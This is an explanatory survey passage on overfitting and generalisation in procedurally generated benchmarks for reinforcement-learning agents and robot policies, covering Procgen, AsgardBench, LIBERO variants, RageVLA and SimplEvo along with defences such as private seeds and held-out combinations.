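Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. To measure how many levels an agent needs to generalise, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on held-out ones. The agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. For comparing methods, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy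 one. They chose 500 because generalisation is only starting to appear at about that number.

In many of the games, agents also did better on their *training* levels once the training set was large enough, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide range of levels acts as a curriculum, so what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

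Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents on varied levels in a fixed order. The agent always started on the same first level and moved to the next only after finishing the one before, so the levels amounted to one long task that always started the same way. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

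Training on more generated levels remedies overfitting to the training levels. This doesn't help with most language-model agents, because they aren't trained on the benchmark. For them, overfitting to the test set is the bigger concern.

### One fixed test set or fresh seeds

Tupini and colleagues kept AsgardBench's 108 instances fixed to make results comparable and reproducible, but the kitchens or their solutions could end up in a model's training data.

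A less obvious problem is reporting only the best of several prompts, which inflates the score even when no model has memorised anything. Suppose a developer writes ten equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of about 76%, and reports the best result. With 108 instances, the standard error is about 4 points. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would be on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, or about 6 points too high. The actual inflation would be somewhat smaller, because all ten prompts are tested on the same kitchens and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

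Fresh seeds deal with both problems, since no one can have tuned an agent to kitchens that didn't exist. But they make comparisons noisier. If $\hat q_A$ and $\hat q_B$ are the scores of two models, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_A - \hat q_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat q_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat q_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat q_A, \hat q_B).$$

When both models face the same kitchens, the covariance is usually positive, because a cluttered kitchen is hard for both. If each model gets its own kitchens, the covariance is zero. In the earlier example, where Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 disagreed on 18 instances, the standard error of the difference was 3.9 points with shared kitchens and would have been about 6 with separate ones. Matching the precision of the 108 shared kitchens would take about 250 separate kitchens for each model.

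One could also draw a new set for each round of testing and run every model on it. This keeps the comparison fair, but rerunning the old models costs money, and some may no longer be available. Even on a fixed set, scores can still vary between runs. Tupini and colleagues attribute the variation between their runs to randomness in both the simulator and the models.

Many published comparisons are inconclusive even on fixed sets. Jiang and colleagues collected claims of a new best result and asked whether the two overall scores were enough to prove an improvement, whatever the outcomes on individual instances. They were enough for only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv. The share was higher on RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%), partly because fewer papers report results on them and the scores are further apart. Some of the remaining claims may well be true. Jiang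 and colleagues want benchmarks with fixed sets to require papers to report the outcome of every instance, so that anyone could run a paired test and detect much smaller improvements.

There is little sign that developers overfit fixed test sets in robotics, since new samples from the official generators barely changed the scores on LIBERO and CALVIN. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original procedure and found the ranking of models largely unchanged. Neither result is strong evidence about language models trained on large parts of the web. Evaluators could check AsgardBench for overfitting by generating another 108 kitchens and comparing the scores. For a model that scores around 76%, a drop of less than about 12 points could be due to chance.

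### Learning the generator

New seeds produce new kitchens, but the kitchens still follow the generator's rules. In AsgardBench, every kitchen has one mug, the objects for the task are in plain view, and most of the branches depend on dirt or a blocked sink. A model trained on thousands of such kitchens could learn never to look in a cupboard for a clean mug. It would do well on any number of new seeds, but in a real kitchen it would wash a dirty mug even when there were clean ones in the cupboard.

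Justesen and colleagues found a clear case of this overfitting in Frogs, their version of *Frogger*, in which the player crosses roads and rivers. Their generator puts the player in the lowest row and the goal in the highest, then makes each row in between road, water or forest. They trained agents by starting with easy levels and adjusting the difficulty by 0.01 after each win or loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest difficulty, which was comparable to that of the human-designed levels, the agents won 57% of new generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones.

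Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators can produce around $10^{8}$ levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty, so the number of possible levels was not the problem. A generator can produce that many levels and still make them all alike in some respect that matters.

Learning from a generator doesn't always fail in this way. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, agents reached 63% of the maximum score on generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. This result is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a single training run. But in Zelda, agents trained on endless generated levels scored at most 0.96 on the fifth human-designed level, about half the score of agents trained on the other four human-designed levels.

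These experiments date from 2018 and used small networks, so they show that an agent can overfit a generator, but not how readily current models do. To find out, researchers can test current models on scenes from another source, such as rooms laid out by hand or by a second generator developed independently of the first. Justesen and colleagues also plotted their generated levels alongside the human-designed ones to see how much they overlapped. Benchmark designers can do this before training any agents, although the plot only shows the features they chose to measure.

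### Training on the announced changes

LIBERO-Plus, which tests robot policies under seven kinds of change, comes with a training set that contains those changes. *Libra-VLA* gives scores for a policy of the same name with and without this extra training, and for OpenVLA-OFT as well. The table shows success rates in percent. (The OpenVLA-OFT figures differ by a few points from those in the previous section.)

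| Change | Libra-VLA, without | Libra-VLA, with | OpenVLA-OFT, without | OpenVLA-OFT, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera | 68.9 | 94.5 | 56.4 | 92.8 |
| Arm pose | 48.8 | 41.8 | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 92.7 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| Light | 97.9 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 94.9 |
| Textures | 93.4 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| Noise | 86.3 | 93.7 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Layout | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Average | 79.5 | 82.3 | 69.6 | 79.6 |

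Two policies can have nearly the same average score even if only one has practised the changes being tested. Libra-VLA scored 79.5% without the training set, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.6% with it. When trained on this set, both policies did far better when the camera moved but hardly any better when the layout changed, and they became slightly worse at starting from a different arm pose. The extra training therefore taught them to handle new viewpoints without making them more robust in general.

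Singh and Kanjilal (2026) went further in *RageVLA* and wrote their own generator. Their policy, also called RageVLA, scores 72% on LIBERO-PRO, the highest of the vision-language-action models, compared with 53% for $\pi_{0.5}$. It has 0.21 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as $\pi_{0.5}$. A version with 0.27 billion parameters scored only one point higher.

They started with LIBERO's human demonstrations and cut each one into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing. They then put the objects somewhere else and moved the recorded gripper positions along with them:

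$$\tilde T_e = \tilde T_o\, T_o^{-1}\, T_e.$$

Here $T_e$ is the gripper's recorded position and orientation, $T_o$ is the object's at the time of the recording, and $\tilde T_o$ is the object's new position and orientation. The gripper therefore approaches the object in the same way wherever the object is. Dreczkowski and colleagues' one-look robot used the same method while carrying out a task, but Singh and Kanjilal used it to make training data. They ran every new demonstration in the simulator and kept only those that worked, which left 132,610 for training. Most of the layouts put objects anywhere within reach. Other rules moved tasks to different rooms and table surfaces, and a language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

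The policy also receives the scene in a convenient form, as a list of objects and their positions. A separate vision network produces this list, with a typical position error of less than 3 mm, and a smaller network uses it, together with the images and the instruction, to choose the movements.

| LIBERO-PRO change | Directly varied in RageVLA's training | RageVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
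| Position of objects | Yes | 59% | 21% |
| Surroundings | Yes | 86% | 53% |
| Wording | Yes | 93% | 96% |
| Task | No | 52% | 1% |
| Look of objects | No | 72% | 96% |

The 1% for changed tasks probably understates what $\pi_{0.5}$ can do. LIBERO-PRO's loader takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes, so a policy may receive the old instruction while the benchmark checks for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which instruction each published result used. They cite an independent rerun, described in an online discussion, in which $\pi_{0.5}$ got the right instruction and succeeded 26% of the time. Using that figure would raise its total to about 58% and cut RageVLA's lead from 19 points to 14. The same fault could explain some of the near-zero scores on changed tasks in the previous section.

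There is good evidence that RageVLA is more robust and that Singh and Kanjilal did not just fit it to the test. They used no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, and almost no demonstration kept LIBERO's original layout, yet the policy solves 96% of the standard tasks. It also acts on the positions it perceives. When they gave each object the position of another while leaving the camera images correct, success on the original layouts of the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas the swap would not have affected a policy that replayed a remembered movement.

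They also moved the target object gradually further away. At 28 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 10.5%. Along the other axis, the rates were 49.5% and 7%. The experiment also shows that a tenth of the undefined unit in LIBERO-PRO's displacement test is 7 cm, so in that test OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ stopped succeeding beyond 14 cm and $\pi_{0.5}$ beyond 28 cm. At 35 cm, half of the test episodes were impossible for any policy, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket had fallen off the table. A solver check like AsgardBench's would have caught these episodes.

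The last row of the table is evidence that RageVLA was fitted to the test. Singh and Kanjilal didn't vary colours or textures in training, and when the look of objects changed, RageVLA did much worse than $\pi_{0.5}$, scoring 45% against 92% on the Long suite. Three of LIBERO-PRO's five changes correspond closely to one of their training rules. They wrote those rules after LIBERO-PRO had shown which changes defeat other policies, so they knew what kinds of variation would help even if they never opened the test files.

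RageVLA can find and grasp LIBERO's objects wherever they stand, which is a useful skill that $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly lacks. But its 72% score doesn't estimate how well it would cope with an unannounced change. Its vision network recognises only LIBERO's objects, so it couldn't begin a task that involved an unfamiliar one. The comparison also doesn't show whether the data or the network's design accounts for the difference, because Singh and Kanjilal didn't test them separately and trained each version only once.

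A policy can also improve without training on the changes. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, took a policy that learns partly by generating an image of what the camera will show a moment later, and had it predict a compact description of that image instead. On a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, its success rate rose from 65.3% to 80.0%. Extra training data can't explain the gain, because they kept the data, the architecture and the amount of training the same. The 80% is the best result from five versions, so it is probably slightly inflated by selection, but even the worst version reached 69.7%.

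### Training data from beside the test

SimplerEnv's rules don't restrict the training data. People read a high score as evidence that a policy can transfer its skills from a real robot to the simulator, but this assumes the policy trained on videos of a real robot, as SimplerEnv policies usually do.

Jiang and colleagues used this freedom to remove the gap between training and test conditions. They trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, using demonstrations from a scripted expert in conditions very close to those of the official test. These policies succeeded in one fewer trial than X-VLA (94.8% against 95.8%), which had been trained on a broad range of data from real and simulated robots.

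The small policies aren't better than X-VLA, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim they are. X-VLA may have reached its score by generalising, but the score alone can't show that, because a specialised policy that can't generalise gets almost the same score. The problem is much smaller on LIBERO, CALVIN, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. Their standard training data are close to the test, so a high score there shouldn't be taken as evidence that a policy can generalise across a large gap between the two.

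A developer could do something similar with AsgardBench. Its generator can make thousands of kitchens, and its solver can supply a correct list of actions for each. A small model trained on this data might do very well on the 108 test kitchens without having seen any of them. It would have learned rules such as "wash a dirty plate before serving toast". Following such rules is legitimate closed-loop behaviour, but the model's score would not be comparable with that of a general-purpose model that worked out the same steps from the prompt.

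Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks either restrict the training data or make developers report how close it is to the test. They also describe work by Lewis and colleagues, who found that most test questions in popular question-answering datasets had an answer or a near-paraphrase in the training data, and that models did much worse on the rest. A robotics benchmark could similarly report one score for starting scenes that resemble a training scene and another for those that don't.

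### Hidden seeds and hidden generators

The main defences protect against different things:

| Defence | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private seeds | Learning the test instances; passing after training on too few levels | Learning the generator; training on the announced changes |
| Private generator | Learning the generator; making training data beside the test | Tuning through repeated submissions |
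| Held-out combinations | Learning a separate response to each familiar scene | Changes in anything the generator never varies |
| New branch types | Learning the generator's usual branches; training on the announced changes | Training on the new branches after publication |
| Disclosure of training data | Mistaking practice for generalisation | The practice itself |
| Memory frozen before testing | Learning from the test scenes during evaluation | Learning the generator from the training scenes |

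Private seeds are the easiest defence, since the designers only have to keep some numbers secret. They should choose the seeds from a large range, because if the generator is public and every seed is below 10,000, a developer can produce all the possible test scenes and train on them.

Competitions used hidden tests well before the current agents existed. Justesen and colleagues mention three in which the organisers ran submitted programs on levels the entrants had never seen: a Doom competition, one that used the same collection of games as the researchers' own experiments, and OpenAI's Retro Contest. None of the three generated its levels procedurally. Hidden tests still leak a little information whenever organisers return a score, because entrants can submit ten versions and keep the best. Limiting the number of submissions helps, as does saving one set of instances for a single final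 test.

A private generator hides much more, including the objects, the rules and the types of branch, so developers can't make training scenes that closely resemble the test scenes. But outsiders can't check the benchmark either. Singh and Kanjilal found LIBERO-PRO's impossible scenes and the fault with its instructions because the files were public. If the files had been private, people might have kept blaming the policies for the failures. Designers could keep the current generator private and publish it when they replace it, so that others can at least check the old results.

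### New combinations and new branches

Evaluators can learn much even from a public generator if they leave certain combinations out of training. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real robot arm in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In one scenario, they gave it 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then asked it to rotate the banana, a combination of action and object that was missing from the demonstrations.

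They ran four such scenarios and awarded up to three points per attempt, one each for handling the right object, performing the right action and completing the task. The scores are percentages of the available points, not success rates.

| Policy | Familiar pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| OTTER | 93.8 | 30.6 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| w²VLA | 95.1 | 91.7 |

OTTER and $\pi_{0.5}$ usually went to the right object and then did what they had practised with it, so they moved the banana back instead of rotating it. Their scores on the familiar pairs didn't reveal this. Tsagkas and colleagues developed the third policy, w²VLA. It receives the object's location and the skill's name separately, and during training they often hid the detailed image features so that it couldn't infer the skill from the object's appearance. With six attempts at each combination, the individual results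 are rough, but a gap similar to the one between 38 and 92 appears in all four scenarios.

The same design would suit AsgardBench. Developers could train on kitchens with a dirty mug and a clear sink, and on kitchens with a clean mug and a blocked sink, while the evaluator keeps the kitchens with both problems for the test. An agent that had learned how to respond to each problem would have to combine the two responses. Six facts with two values each already give 64 combinations, so training can cover every value of every fact while leaving out most combinations. But the test works only if developers don't train on the held-out combinations, so it depends on them disclosing what they trained on.

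A policy that handles new combinations can still fail when something that stayed constant in training changes. Tsagkas and colleagues also trained w²VLA on LIBERO's 40 standard tasks and gave it the exact outlines of the relevant objects, because some of LIBERO's objects don't look like their names. It solved 88.6% of the unchanged tasks but 9.8% after the camera moved. The policy had learned to turn a location in the image into a movement in a way that is correct for only one camera position.

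Designers can test for overfitting by adding new types of branch. In the coffee task, the machine could be broken, or there could be a second, clean mug behind a cupboard door. Practising with dirty dishes would help very little with either. RageVLA's poor results with new colours and textures show how much can be learned from testing one unpractised kind of change. Each new type works best the first time, because developers can then include it in their training. The image or feedback must also show the agent what has changed. If an agent fails because it has no way to tell that the machine is broken, its failure isn't evidence about whether it can adapt. Testing the tasks on people would catch such cases better than using a solver that already knows the state of every object.

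### Agents that learn during the test

Some agents keep notes on earlier attempts and use them later. An agent that keeps adding notes during the test can learn the test scenes while it is being evaluated. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoid this by freezing the notes of their system, SimplEvo, before the test.

SimplEvo uses GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated two-armed robot directly. Before its first attempt at a task, the model watches one demonstration and writes down the steps and what the finished result looks like, without any coordinates. After each of up to 15 training episodes, it rewrites a second set of notes about what went wrong and how to recover. These notes can't exceed 32 kilobytes. Yao and colleagues then freeze both sets of notes and test the agent on different scenes.

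On EBench, a benchmark with 26 tasks and 510 test scenes, adding the second set of notes raised the success rate from 46.7% to 81.7%. The best policy trained specifically for robot control reached 61.4%. On the tasks that demand the most precision, the notes raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 11.3% to 82.5%.

Fifteen of the tasks were tested on both layouts from training and new ones, which helps show whether the second set of notes contained general lessons or remembered positions. Without these notes, the agent succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on the training layouts and 63.1% on the new ones. It had practised neither, so the new layouts were probably harder. With the notes, it succeeded in 83.1% and 87.5%, a gain of 9 percentage points on the training layouts and 24 on the new ones. If the agent had been recalling positions, the notes should have helped more on the training layouts.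 In half of the successful episodes, at most about a tenth of the positions to which the agent moved the gripper were within a centimetre of any position in its notes.

Another experiment by Yao and colleagues shows why hiding the scores wouldn't be enough. They let the agent update its notes over a series of scenes without telling it whether it had succeeded. On the last five scenes of each of four tasks, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 35% without the notes and 95% when it was told the outcomes. Even without scores, the agent could see failures for itself, such as a fallen plate. An evaluator who withholds the scores but lets the agent keep updating its notes will still be measuring an agent that has learned from the test.

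Freezing the notes does not remove similarities between the training and test scenes. Seven of EBench's tasks use the same layout in both, so remembered positions could help on those tasks. On RoboDojo, another robot benchmark, SimplEvo succeeded in 52% of attempts at a group of 12 tasks, whether or not the background, lighting, objects and clutter were randomised. Its training scenes had included the same kinds of randomisation, so this result does not show whether it can handle kinds it has not seen.
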